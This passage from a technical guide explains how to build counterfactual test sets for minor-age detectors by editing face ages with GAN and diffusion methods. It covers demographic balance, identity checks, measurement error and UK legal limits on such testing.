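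Even with equal numbers of faces, some groups may be less varied than others. Falkenberg and colleagues used MagFace to measure the similarity between different people of the same group, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average for white subjects was 0.11 for adults and 0.14 at ages 13 to 16, compared with 0.22 and 0.36 for Indian subjects. Part of the difference may arise because MagFace is worse at distinguishing Indian faces. But Falkenberg and colleagues warn that a generator produces less varied faces for groups that were rare in its training data. A test could then contain hundreds of Indian teenagers who resemble one another, and its margin of error would be understated. Recruiting real adults from the rarer groups is the better remedy.

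Quality filters can also upset the balance of the source faces. HDA-SynChildFaces had 667 women and 985 men because the filter rejected women somewhat more often. After the last round of cleaning, the collection had 248 Asian subjects and 286 white ones. Very young-looking faces also tended to get low quality scores, so a strict filter may remove the young-looking adults most needed for a boundary test. Testers should report how many faces each filter removed from each group. If an edit fails at one age, the simplest way to keep the ages comparable is to drop that person at every age, as Falkenberg and colleagues did.

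Skin tone varies widely within every racial group, so it needs its own measurement, for example on the ten-shade Monk scale. This matters because a detector may respond differently to wrinkles or shadows on dark and light skin. Ancestry also matters because it affects the shape of the face. Zhong and colleagues measured growth only in people of European ancestry, so their measurements may not describe how other faces mature.

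Separate results for each group also require a larger sample. Two sexes and six ancestry groups make 12 combinations, so testing 100 people in each requires 1,200 people and gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points per combination. A tester who can't find that many people can report results by sex and by ancestry separately, but could miss a problem that affects only, say, young Asian women.

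### Legal and ethical limits

The source photographs and every edited version should be ordinary, clothed, non-sexual portraits. In Britain, a tester who edited legal pornography to make the adults look like children would be committing a serious crime, even if the detector being tested had to screen sexual images. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is already illegal when AI made them. British law uses the term "pseudo-photograph" for an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made.

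Law firm PCB Byrne's guide, *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the Act has also made it an offence, since 6 November 2026, to possess or publish pornography showing sexual activity with someone who is, or pretends to be, under 16. The offence covers AI-generated and altered images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. The maximum sentence is three years for possession and five for publication.

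The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply software designed to produce child sexual abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. As of August 2026, that offence had not come into force. The factsheet says the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse images, so it should not cover an ordinary age editor.

Section 111 of the Act, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State create legal defences for authorised people who test technology. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the power is needed because companies risked breaking the law if they checked whether their AI models could produce abuse images. No one is authorised until ministers make regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorise particular testers. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees and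 make breaches punishable by a fine.

Even with such regulations, the defence would probably not cover a test of a minor detector. The Act limits it to testing whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it, not whether a detector recognises a 15-year-old. A tester using ordinary portraits does not need the defence, because the offences it covers concern obscene, indecent or intimate material, but data protection law still applies to photographs of real people. Testers working in other countries have to check the rules there.

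Ordinary portraits of children still need careful storage. The factsheet describes offenders who train image generators on the likeness of a particular child, and a folder showing one child in many poses would be useful to them. Testers should encrypt the files, give access only to named staff, set a deletion date, and leave the faces out of published results unless the people shown have agreed. Editing on the tester's own computers is safer than uploading portraits to a commercial service, which may also refuse to make someone look like a child.

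## Editing age with a GAN

Most age editing with GANs uses StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020 that learned from about 70,000 web portraits. It works in two stages. A small network turns random numbers into a vector w of 512 numbers, and the generator then builds a face from w. Researchers call the space of these vectors W. A tester can change the age of a face in a photograph in five steps:

1. Find a vector w₀ from which the generator reproduces the photograph.
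2. Find a direction d in W along which faces look older.
3. Compute w₁ = w₀ + s·d, where s is the size of the step.
4. Generate the edited image from w₁.
5. Work out how many years a step of a given size adds or removes, and choose s to reach the target age.

The direction d has length 1, so s alone sets how far the face moves. A positive s makes the face older and a negative s makes it younger. The tester needs to find d only once, because the same direction works for every face.

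### Inverting a photograph

The two basic ways to find w₀ are optimisation and encoding. In optimisation, a program starts with a guess at the vector, then repeatedly generates an image from it, compares the image with the photograph and adjusts the vector to reduce the difference. An encoder is a network trained on many faces to output the vector in one pass, which is much faster but usually less exact. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey of the field, also covers hybrids of the two.

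Many real faces have no exact match in W. StyleGAN2 takes in w at 18 points when it makes an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and normally all 18 copies are identical. Letting the copies differ gives 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers to adjust, so the reconstruction can come much closer to the photograph. This larger space is usually called W+. However, the generator was not trained on such mixed vectors, so a face that looks right before the edit may look warped after it.

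*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) compared two encoders to measure this trade-off between fidelity and editability. The first could use W+ freely. Training penalized the second, e4e, when its 18 vectors differed from one another or from the vectors that StyleGAN2 normally uses. On celebrity portraits, e4e reproduced the photographs less faithfully, with an average score of 0.23 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, compared with 0.17 for the first encoder. But when people compared edited faces side by side, they picked e4e's as more realistic 86% of the time. Those edits changed several attributes, not only age.

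More computing time doesn't remove the trade-off. *Cycle Encoding of a StyleGAN Encoder for Improved Reconstruction and Editability* (2022) reports that extra optimisation steps brought the reconstruction closer to the photograph but made it harder to edit, possibly because the vector had overfitted to a single image. *MambaStyle* (2025) proposes a new encoder and still treats balancing reconstruction and editability as the main problem.

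Tests of a minor detector should usually favor editability over accurate reconstruction. An encoder may lose an earring or blur the background, but this happens before the age changes, so the tester can use the reconstruction instead of the photograph as the starting image, and both images in the pair will have the same loss. If the edit warps the jaw, the warping appears only in the edited image, and the detector could respond to it rather than to the change in age.

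Luevano and colleagues found that inversion tends to make faces look younger, and starting from the reconstruction also deals with this problem. If a tester compared an edited face with the original photograph, part of any drop in estimated age would come from the inversion. The tester can measure that part with a null edit, which is an image put through the whole process with no intended change of age.

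### Fitting a direction for age

In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found directions by generating 500,000 faces and using a classifier to score each one for age, gender, smile, glasses and pose. For age, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, and trained a linear classifier on most of these to separate old from young by their vectors. A linear classifier divides the latent space with a flat boundary, and d is the direction at right angles to that boundary.

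Luevano and colleagues used regression on real photographs instead. They inverted each photograph and fitted a weighted sum of the 512 numbers to predict the person's age. The direction is the vector of weights, scaled to length 1.

Both procedures use anything in the photographs that predicts age, whether it is an effect of age or only accompanies it. For example, older people wear glasses more often. If the rest of the vector predicts age imperfectly, the numbers that control glasses improve the prediction, so they get some weight in d. A step along d then makes the face older and also makes glasses more likely.

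Shen and colleagues measured these side effects by rerunning the classifier on 2,000 edited faces. In PGGAN, an older generator trained on celebrity portraits, an edit that raised the age score by 0.50 also raised the score for looking male by 0.35. In the W space of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, an age edit raised the age score by 0.54 and the male score by only 0.03, but the glasses score by 0.20. The two generators were also trained on different photographs, so the improvement can't be credited to W alone.

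Long steps cause further damage. Shen and colleagues found that moving too far changed faces so severely that they no longer looked like the same person. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2024) also note in *MyTimeMachine* that moving in a straight direction often fails for large changes of age. This is another reason to build a boundary test from people of about 20, who need only a short step to look 16.

### Removing glasses from the age direction

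If someone has labelled glasses, a tester can fit a direction for them too and subtract it from the age direction. This is orthogonalisation. Let g be the glasses direction, also of length 1. A step of size s along d changes the glasses score in proportion to s × (d·g), where d·g is the sum of the products of matching entries. To make this zero, subtract the part of d that points along g:

d′ = d − (d·g)g

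The new direction has no glasses component, because d′·g = d·g − (d·g)(g·g), and g·g is 1.

Suppose for illustration that w had only two numbers, with d = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8). A step of 10 along d raises the age score by 10 and the glasses score by 6. The correction gives

d·g = 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

d′ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The length of d′ is 0.8, so dividing d′ by 0.8 gives the unit direction (0.8, −0.6). A step of 10 in this direction raises the age score by only 8, so the tester needs a step of 12.5 to raise it by 10. That step moves the face by (10, −7.5) and changes the glasses score by 10 × 0.6 − 7.5 × 0.8 = 0, as intended.

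But the corrected edit also moves the face by −7.5 in the second number, which the original edit left alone. If that number also controls how soft the light is, and the light has not been labelled, the corrected edit changes the light when the original did not. Orthogonalisation protects labelled attributes but can increase unwanted changes in unlabelled ones. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) corrected for seven labelled attributes in this way when they tested gender classifiers in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*. They afterwards found that earrings, which they had not labelled, might matter too.

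With several attributes, the tester has to subtract the part of d that lies in the space spanned by their directions. Subtracting the part along each direction one at a time can undo an earlier correction, unless the directions are at right angles to each other.

The correction also assumes that a step in a given direction changes the glasses score by the same amount wherever the face starts, which is only roughly true. If glasses tend to appear once a face looks 50, for example, a straight direction fitted to all ages fits the relation poorly, and subtracting it leaves some of the effect. In StyleGAN's W space, Shen and colleagues found that the directions for different attributes were already almost at right angles, so the subtraction hardly changed them. But making faces older still added glasses to some of them.

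A tester should subtract only the directions for features that the edit's specification keeps constant, not everything that correlates with age. If the edit is meant to grey the hair, subtracting a grey-hair direction produces a 60-year-old whose hair has not aged.

### AgeSynth and the conversion of steps into years

AgeSynth is the most useful recent example of the whole method. It derives its age direction from 1,336 photographs in UTKFace, a public collection with age labels. None of the photographs show people aged 18 to 25. Before inverting the photographs, Luevano and colleagues enlarged them with CodeFormer, a program that restores detail in faces. CodeFormer may have altered the skin, which matters because the age direction is supposed to describe ageing skin.

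To convert steps along d into years, they divided 3,494 other photographs into nine age groups. They moved each face along d by a series of steps, generated an image at each step and ran an age estimator on it. For each group, they averaged the estimates at each step and fitted a curve. The groups need separate curves because the effect of a step on estimated age depends on the starting age. The curves bend most for the youngest and oldest people.

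To plan an edit, the tester finds the steps for the starting age and the target age on the curve for the person's group, then subtracts the starting step from the target step. Suppose the curve for people aged 18 to 25 gives an estimated age of 22 at a step of 1, 20 at a step of 0 and 17 at a step of −2. A reconstruction that looks 20 needs a step of −2 − 0 = −2 to look 17. The starting age should be the estimated age of the reconstruction. If the tester instead enters the person's real age, say 22, the calculation gives −2 − 1 = −3, and the face comes out younger than 17.

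Even with the right starting age, the curve describes an average. The same step can change the faces of two 20-year-olds differently, so the tester has to check each edited face and not just trust the calculation.

The missing ages are a more serious weakness for a boundary test. The calibration included a group aged 18 to 25, so it can correct the length of the step at those ages, but not how the step changes the face. A direction fitted to people under 18 and people over 25 mostly describes the average difference between children and adults. The real changes between 17 and 21 are small and may be of a different kind, so an edit from 21 to 17 could give a face childlike features that few 17-year-olds have. A tester could refit the direction to photographs of people aged 13 to 25 and compare the results. This would take fairly little work, because the method needs only about 1,300 labelled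 photographs and no retraining of the generator.

Luevano and colleagues checked whether the edited faces still matched the originals with two face recognition systems, IResNet50 and EdgeFace-S, because many earlier studies had relied on only one. For each starting age, they looked for the range of ages within which 75% of the edited faces still matched. With IResNet50, children's faces could be made many years older and elderly people's faces many years younger, but neither could be changed much in the opposite direction. Middle-aged people's faces could be made much older or much younger. EdgeFace-S gave wider ranges for every group and still matched children's faces edited to look anywhere from 2 to 30.

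The range depends a good deal on the recogniser, and a tester who used only EdgeFace-S would accept edits that IResNet50 rejects. At the edge of either range, one face in four failed to match.

Other versions of the edit changed only some of the 512 numbers, chosen by statistical methods that rank them by importance to identity and age. All of these versions allowed a larger change of age before the same share of faces stopped matching. However, the published collection of invented people was made with the plain linear edit, so anyone who uses its 200,000 images should run an identity check first.

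### Networks trained to change age

A linear edit adds the same vector to every face, varying only the size of the step, whereas a network trained to edit age can make a different change for each face and target age. Two designs from 2020 and 2021 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still compare newer methods with them.

*Lifespan Age Transformation Synthesis* (Or-El, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) presents a GAN designed to change the shape of the head. Earlier methods mostly left head shape alone and added or removed wrinkles. One part of the GAN extracts the person's features, another turns the target age into a code, and a decoder combines the two into a new image. There are almost no photographs of the same people from infancy to old age, so the network learned from unrelated portraits. During training, it had to produce faces that a discriminator classified as real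 faces from the target age group. It also had to turn each edited face back into the original, and to return the input when the target was the person's own age group.

The drawback for testing minor detectors is the network's age groups. It learned six: 0–2, 3–6, 7–9, 15–19, 30–39 and 50–69. It produces ages in between by mixing the codes of the two nearest groups. The 15–19 group contains both minors and adults, so a face generated for it can't be labelled as either. The network also had no training examples from ages 10 to 14 or 20 to 29.

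In a user study, people judged the new method's faces for the 15–19 age group to be 12.7 years off target on average, compared with 19.3 years for an older method, IPCGAN. They thought both methods kept the person's identity in all 50 of these faces. For the 50–69 group, the new method's faces were off by 9.8 years and IPCGAN's by 28.4, but they thought the new method kept the person's identity in 41 of 50 faces and IPCGAN in all 50. IPCGAN's strong results on identity are partly because it changed the faces very little.

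Lifespan also changes faces that should stay as they are. *Disentangled Lifespan Face Synthesis* (2021), a follow-up by another team, shows an example where Lifespan's output for a person's current age group looks very different from the photograph. Testers could detect this problem with a null edit.

SAM (Style-based Age Manipulation) accepts a target age in years instead of an age group. Alaluf, Patashnik and Cohen-Or (2021), in *Only a Matter of Style*, kept StyleGAN2 fixed and trained an encoder to control it. An existing encoder first inverts the photograph into a vector in W+. SAM's own encoder takes the photograph and the target age and outputs a correction to that vector. StyleGAN2 then generates the face from the sum. Because the correction depends on both the face and the age, the path from young to old can curve. In example pictures, SAM made people older without adding the glasses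 that the linear method gave them.

SAM's training uses a pretrained age estimator to reduce the gap between each output's estimated age and the target age. It also uses ArcFace, a face recognition model, to make the output more similar to the original photograph. Other loss terms keep the pixels similar, especially in the middle of the picture, and penalize differences between the original and the result of editing the output back to the starting age.

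Real people look less like themselves after many years, so Alaluf and colleagues relaxed the identity requirement for larger changes. They multiplied it by

weight = 0.75 + 0.25 × cos(π × |target age − starting age| / 100)

where the angle is in radians. The weight is 0.997 for an edit from 20 to 15 and 0.75 for an edit from 15 to 65. An edit across the age boundary thus gets almost the full pressure to stay the same person.

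Viewers preferred SAM to Lifespan and a third method for most ages. When the target was 30, 80% chose SAM's face as the best match for that age. When the target was 5, Lifespan won by 55% to 45%. Alaluf and colleagues explain that photographs with age labels mostly show adults, so the estimator that guided SAM may be weak on young children.

This dependence on an estimator is SAM's main problem as a tool for testing detectors. Training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, whether or not the face looks younger to a person. Qi and colleagues add that such estimators are unreliable across ethnic groups and individual patterns of ageing. A minor detector that makes the same mistakes as SAM's estimator would appear to respond very well to SAM's faces. The same estimator is also a poor way to check whether the edit worked.

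### What researchers use now

By 2025 most new work on age editing had moved to diffusion models. *TimeMachine* (Mi, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes GANs as the approach of early methods and includes SAM among the systems it compares with its own diffusion model. Researchers still use GANs when they want a latent space they already understand well, as in AgeSynth. Luevano and colleagues also compared their linear edit with SAM on example faces and found that theirs changed hair colour, skin tone and the area around the eyes more naturally.

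MyTimeMachine (Qi et al., 2025) builds on SAM. It adds a small network trained on 10 to 50 photographs of one person, taken over 20 to 40 years. This network adjusts SAM's vector so that the edited face resembles how the person looked at the target age. Training compares each edited face with photographs of the person within three years of that age, so a volunteer would have to supply pictures from their teens for the method to show them accurately at 16. Qi and colleagues tested it on 12 celebrities. For most tests of minor detectors, the extra work isn't worth it, because the edited face only has to look like a believable 16-year-old. The method could be useful if the tester also plans to compare the edited faces with real photographs of the same people.

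| Method | Tends to preserve | Tends to lose or change | Control near age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear direction, as in AgeSynth | Most of the picture, over short steps | Glasses and other features that accompany age; identity over long steps | Any age, but AgeSynth's direction had no examples from 18 to 25 |
| Lifespan | Gender, through separate models for men and women; glasses and thick beards, even when they should go | Background and clothing, which it removes before editing; some identity in large edits | Poor, since 15–19 is a single group |
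| SAM | Hair colour and style; recognisable identity | Background details and unusual poses; it rarely shows receding hair | Any age from 5 to 100, as judged by its estimator |
| MyTimeMachine | Resemblance to the person's real appearance | Accuracy at ages far from those in the person's photographs | Good only with photographs from the teens |

SAM tends to leave hair unchanged, which is a fault in a film but may be an advantage in a test. If the specification requires hair to stay the same, SAM already largely meets this requirement. If it requires greying, testers can use a separate edit suggested by Alaluf and colleagues, which replaces a few of the 18 vectors with those of another face. This changes the hair colour but can also change the lighting.

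For a test at the age boundary, a linear direction refitted to people aged 13 to 25 is probably the best GAN method to start with, because the tester can see exactly what went into it. Running SAM on the same faces gives a useful comparison. If human viewers judge both sets to be the same age but the detector responds to only one, a side effect of the editing is a likely cause. If the detector responds equally to both, a side effect is less likely but still possible, because both methods generate their images with StyleGAN2 and may share faults that only a different kind of generator would reveal.

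## Editing age with a diffusion model

In the simplest diffusion edit, the tester adds noise to a photograph and the model removes it while following a description such as "photo of a 17-year-old". The model replaces what the noise hid with details that fit the description. Some of the photograph still shows through the noise, so the result resembles the original person. The degree of resemblance depends mainly on how much noise the tester adds.

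### How much noise to add

Most current models don't work on pixels directly. An encoder compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, z₀, and a decoder turns the finished array back into a picture. The noised version is

z = √a × z₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the tester adds more noise. Suppose a small scar raises one of the numbers in z₀ by 1.

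| a | What remains of the scar | Typical size of the noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

The model will probably restore the scar at a = 0.9, because the scar stands out from the noise. At a = 0.1 the noise hides the scar, so the model draws ordinary skin.

Large features survive noise better than small ones. If a broad jaw raises 100 of the numbers by 1 each, their average has only a tenth as much noise as a single number. Even at a = 0.1, the jaw contributes 0.32 against noise of about 0.095, so it is about as visible as the scar was at a = 0.9. Light noise therefore lets the model redraw the skin but not the shape of the face, so an edit meant to turn an adult into a minor gives an adult face with smooth skin. Reshaping the jaw takes much more noise, which also removes the small marks that make a person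 recognisable.

In *From Cradle to Cane*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off between preserving identity and reaching the target age on 100 faces, using three noise levels and age changes of 1 to 60 years. The lowest noise level preserved identity best for every age change but missed the target age, especially when the change was large. The highest level came closer to the target age but preserved less of the person's identity.

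Their editor, Cradle2Cane, therefore chooses the noise level by the size of the age change. It uses the lowest level for changes of up to 5 years, the middle level for up to 20, and the highest beyond that. This helps produce good pictures but can mislead a tester. For a 23-year-old source, the edit to 18 gets the lowest level and the edit to 17 gets the middle one, so a detector's output might jump between 18 and 17 because of the extra noise rather than age. The tester should use one noise level for all versions of a person, including the null edit. Otherwise the null edit, with an age change of zero, gets the least noise and understates the side effects of the real edits.

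### FADING: inversion and attention control

Random noise destroys details that the edit should keep. Inversion avoids this by finding the particular noise from which the model would reproduce the photograph. Chen and Lathuilière (2023), in *Face Aging via Diffusion-based Editing*, combined inversion with control over where the edit takes effect. Their system, FADING, was the first to adapt a large text-to-image model to age editing, and researchers still compare newer systems with it. It works in four steps:

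1. Train Stable Diffusion, an existing text-to-image model, a little further on 150 face photographs, with descriptions such as "photo of a 25 year old person".
2. Estimate the age of the person in the new photograph with an age estimator, and write the same kind of description for it.
3. Invert the photograph using that description.
4. Replace the age in the description and remove the noise again.

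To invert an image, a program runs the denoising steps backwards, adding the noise that the network predicts at each step. Small errors build up along the way, and a technique called guidance makes them worse. At each step the network makes one prediction with the description and another with an empty description, and the program combines them:

prediction = w × (with description) + (1 − w) × (with empty description)

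A weight w above 1 exaggerates the effect of the description. With w = 7.5, predictions of 0.30 and 0.28 give 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.28 = 0.43, well above both. FADING uses a correction called null-text inversion, which adjusts the numbers that represent the empty description, separately at each step, until the denoising path leads back to the original photograph.

Attention control then limits the edit to the parts of the picture that depend on age. As the network removes noise, it calculates how strongly each word in the description applies to each part of the image. These weights form an attention map. FADING saves the maps from the reconstruction and reuses them for the first 80% of the steps that produce the edited face. The saved maps largely fix where the model draws the changes for the new age. When Chen and Lathuilière left the starting age out of the description, the face barely changed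 except for slight differences in hair colour.

FADING has two side effects that matter when testing a minor detector. First, its edits slightly change skin tone. Stable Diffusion produces the same shift without the extra training, so the shift comes from the underlying model. Second, FADING replaces "man" or "woman" with "boy" or "girl" for ages below 15, because the adult words worked badly for children. Edits to 14 and 15 therefore differ by a word as well as a number, and "boy" may be associated with particular hairstyles or clothes. A tester can avoid this change in wording by using only target ages of 15 and over, or check for a sudden change in the pictures between 14 and 15.

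Sex is also harder to preserve at younger ages. Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, assigned the original gender to 96% of faces edited to 20–29, 88% of those edited to 15–19 and 68% of those edited to 10–14. Some of this drop may reflect Face++'s own difficulty with children's faces.

### Giving the model a description of the person

In identity conditioning, a diffusion model also receives a numerical description of the original face, usually from a face recognition model. Cradle2Cane does this in the second of two passes. The first pass changes the age and allows the face to look less like the original person. The second adds a small amount of noise to the result, then removes it using the description of the original face.

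Face recognition models encode age as well as identity, so their description of a 45-year-old pulls the edited face back towards 45. To weaken this pull, Liu and colleagues generate several versions of the person with different amounts of noise and compute a recognition vector for each. These vectors should share the person's identity and differ mostly in age, so the researchers strengthen what the vectors have in common relative to their differences.

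The researchers tested the parts of the system on celebrity portraits, using Qwen-VL, a vision-language model, to estimate age and score identity from 1 to 100. Without the adaptive noise or the identity descriptions, edits missed the target age by 8.9 years on average and scored 68.9 for identity. Adaptive noise alone cut the error to 3.9 years but lowered the identity score to 59.7. Adding the identity descriptions to complete the system raised the identity score to 70.3 and the error to 4.6 years.

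These averages cover target ages from 0 to 80, and the study gives no separate error for ages near 18. MiVOLO, the age estimator that can also use the body, guided Cradle2Cane's training. A detector built on MiVOLO would therefore have an unfair advantage in a test with these faces, just as a detector built on the estimator that guided the GAN editor SAM would have with SAM's faces.

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) show in *AgeBooth* how the strength of identity conditioning affects apparent age. The model multiplies the influence of the identity description by a strength setting, then adds it to the influence of the text. At 0.1, the faces didn't resemble the person enough. At 0.5, they had wrinkles and beards that didn't suit the target age, so Zhu and colleagues chose 0.3.

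AgeBooth is an add-on for generators that make new portraits of a given person. Without it, two of these generators, PuLID and InfiniteYou, made faces that looked too old when asked for 15-year-olds based on photographs of middle-aged people. MiVOLO's age estimates averaged 24.1 for PuLID's faces and 26.4 for InfiniteYou's. If a tester labelled such faces "15", a detector that classified them as adults would be marked wrong even though the faces look adult.

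AgeBooth brought the averages down to 16.8 and 18.5. It trains one small add-on with about ten pictures of people aged 10 to 20, trains another with pictures of people aged 70 to 80, and blends the two for ages in between. The choice of training pictures matters a lot. With PuLID, using 20 pictures instead of 10 lowered the average age from 16.8 to 12.3. The blending is also doubtful near 18. If the scale were linear, a 21-year-old's face would be made with nine-tenths of the younger add-on and one-tenth of the older one, which could add signs of old age that people of 21 don't have.

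AgeBooth used MiVOLO both to select its training pictures and to evaluate its results, so the true errors may be larger. It also generates a new pose, clothes and background for each portrait, so the portraits are unsuitable as counterfactual pairs.

### How accurate the edits are near 18

The newest of these systems, *Face Time Traveller* (Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues, 2026), keeps FADING's general plan but makes an edit in about 5 seconds instead of 130. It replaces the slow search for a good inversion with a direct correction. At each step, the program moves the editing path towards the path recorded during inversion. It multiplies this correction by e^(−1.2θ), where θ is the angle between the paths in radians, so it corrects less where the edit needs to depart from the original. The factor is 0.55 at an angle of 0.5 and 0.30 at an angle of 1.

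The system also varies its attention control from step to step. In the early steps, it reuses the maps that connect words to parts of the image. In the middle steps, it blends old and new maps. In the late steps, it reuses maps that connect parts of the image to one another, which preserve the structure of the face.

A vision-language model writes the descriptions, which include skin texture and its possible causes, such as sun exposure. For a test of age alone, the descriptions of the original and edited faces should differ only in the stated age.

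The table gives the mean absolute error in years for edits to the ages nearest the boundary.

| Method and test | Target 10–14 | Target 15–19 | Target 20–29 | Age judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FADING, tested by Chen and Lathuilière | 11.2 | 6.9 | 6.2 | Face++ |
| FADING, tested by Kar and colleagues | 13.7 | 7.0 | 11.2 | Face++ |
| Face Time Traveller | 12.3 | 7.1 | 8.9 | Face++ |
| FADING, tested by Zhu and colleagues | – | 2.4 (target 15) | – | MiVOLO |
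| AgeBooth with PuLID | – | 2.8 (target 15) | – | MiVOLO |

An edit aimed at age 17 that misses by seven years produces a face that looks 10 or 24. Taken at face value, none of the Face++ results is good enough for a boundary test unless someone checks every picture.

But the errors also include the age judge's mistakes. Two teams tested FADING with Face++ on the same collection of photographs, and the errors they measured for ages 20 to 29 differ by five years. They may have chosen different photographs from the collection, or Face++ may have changed between the tests. With MiVOLO as the judge, FADING's error at 15 was only 2.4 years. Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, and even within one study, Face Time Traveller was no better than FADING for ages 15 to 19.

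Kar and colleagues also show edits of up to two years in either direction, in which the faces hardly change, as they should in an edit from 17 to 19. However, they give no age measurements for these examples, so readers can't distinguish a correct small edit from no edit. Their test with photographs of the same people at different ages used five celebrities and covered only ages 20 to 80.

### One face has many plausible older versions

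A 20-year-old who spends forty years in the sun will look different at 60 from one who avoids it. *The Aging Multiverse* (Gong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor that shows how one person could look after aging under different conditions. The user gives a target age and a condition, such as hair loss, weight gain, heavy drinking or good skin care. A language model turns the condition into visible features, for example pale skin and sunken eyes for alcohol addiction. Flux, a text-to-image model closely related to diffusion models, then makes the edit without further training.

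Gong and colleagues tested the system on 12 celebrities and 11 other people. The average age error, measured by an automatic estimator, was 9.5 years for the celebrities and 13.9 years for the others. The system only covers ages 20 to 90, so these results don't show how accurate it is for minors.

The idea still applies to tests of minor detectors. Any single edit shows one of many faces that the person might plausibly have had. If a detector estimates that a man's edited face is 31, it might estimate 27 or 36 for another equally believable edit. For the same reason, real photographs are a limited standard for judging edits. Gong and colleagues edited a picture of a young Al Pacino to show him at 60 with hair loss. The edit followed the instruction correctly, but it scored poorly for resemblance to photographs of him at that age because he had kept his hair.

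Most editors don't let the user choose conditions such as sun exposure, so they depend on chance or on the model's tendencies. If the model usually gives older people sun-damaged skin, repeated edits will be consistent but show only a narrow range of the ways people age.

### Editors that follow written instructions

General image editors, such as those built into chatbots, accept a photograph and an instruction like "make this person look 30 and change nothing else". They need no technical setup and can handle difficult poses and backgrounds, but they are harder to use in a controlled test because the tester usually can't set the noise level or see how the model works.

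Two runs with the same photograph and instruction can give different faces, because generation normally involves random choices. Testers who run the model on their own computer can fix the seed, the number that determines those choices. Using the same seed for every target age also reduces how much of the difference between versions comes from chance. Commercial services often don't let users set the seed, so testers who use them should repeat some edits and measure how much the detector's estimates vary.

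Suppose the tester edits n people k times each. Let σₚ be the standard deviation of the detector's response between people, and σᵣ the standard deviation between runs for one person. The standard error of the average response is then

standard error = √((σₚ² + σᵣ²/k) / n)

With 100 people, σₚ = 4 years and σᵣ = 2 years, one run per person gives a standard error of 0.45 years. Five runs per person lower it only to 0.41, while one run each with 200 people gives 0.32. Adding people therefore improves the estimate of an average more than adding runs. Repeated runs matter for claims about individual faces, because a face whose estimates fall on both sides of 18 can get different labels in different runs at the same target age.

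A provider can also replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name. If a tester edits men in March and women in May, a difference between the sexes may be a difference between two versions of the editor. The tester should finish the edits in a short time, mix the groups and target ages in random order, and save every output with its date and exact instruction. The tester can also edit the same 20 faces several times at the start of the work and again at the end. If the results differ more between sessions than between runs within a session, the model has probably changed. All detectors should receive the same saved images, not fresh edits.

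Refusals can be a more serious problem, because they may not happen at random. Shen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Teenager Fool an AI?*, lost 43 of 329 images from their fullest set of edits to failures such as refusals, but saw no systematic link between failures and age among people aged 10 to 21. Other editing models may behave differently. A service that refuses to edit pictures of children must first recognise them, so it contains a minor detector of its own. It is likely to reject the faces that look youngest, which other detectors would probably also classify easily.

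For example, suppose a test set has 100 people aged 17, of whom 60 look young for their age and 40 look mature. A detector labels 90% of the young-looking faces and 30% of the mature ones as minors, or 54 + 12 = 66 of the 100. If the editor refuses to edit half of the young-looking faces, 70 people remain and the detector labels 27 + 12 = 39 of them as minors, or 56%. The detector appears ten percentage points worse only because the editor removed faces that were easier to classify.

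Dropping those people at every target age keeps the ages comparable, but the remaining sample is still unusual. Rewording the instruction until the service accepts it is also a problem, because different faces then get different instructions. It is better to run an editor on the tester's own computer. If that isn't possible, the tester should report the refusals for each age and group and calculate the widest range of rates the missing faces allow. In the example, the detector could have labelled all 30 missing faces "adult" or all "minor", so the true rate lies between 39% and 69%.

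### Whether the age in a prompt can serve as a label

A tester can use a text-to-image model to generate new faces of a stated age without source photographs. Two studies suggest that it is unsafe to treat the age in the prompt as the age of the face.

In *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?*, Novikov, Vranka and colleagues (2025) wrote 12,960 prompts for realistic selfies, covering 212 nationalities, both sexes and 30 ages from 10 to 78. Three generators made a picture for each prompt, and two age estimation models assessed the results. For prompted ages 10 to 19, according to one of these models, JAM, the average error was 1.9 years with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 4.8 years with Flux, so a face requested from Flux at 18 may well look 13 or 23.

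Flux put teenagers in roughly the right order of age, with a correlation of 0.83 between prompted and estimated age for ages 10 to 19. Part of the error may therefore be a consistent shift that a tester could correct. For ages 20 to 29 the correlation was only 0.38, so faces requested at 21 and 28 often looked about the same age.

The errors also differed between groups. On average, JAM estimated that the men Flux generated were 2.2 years older than the prompted age, and the women 0.7 years older. If a tester used the prompted ages as labels, a detector could seem to miss more boys than girls because the generator made the boys look older. With a third generator, Epic Realism, people from Asian countries looked 2.6 years younger than requested. Some of these differences may come from JAM, although Novikov and colleagues report that its biases were smaller on real faces.

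In *When Synthetic Faces Fail*, Götzinger and Frick (2026) tried to improve age control by fine-tuning 199 versions of a text-to-image model, each for one combination of age and sex. They generated 150 faces with each version and trained new age estimators on the resulting 29,850 faces. On held-out data, these estimators were wrong by 21 to 27 years on average, even for ages with plenty of training photographs.

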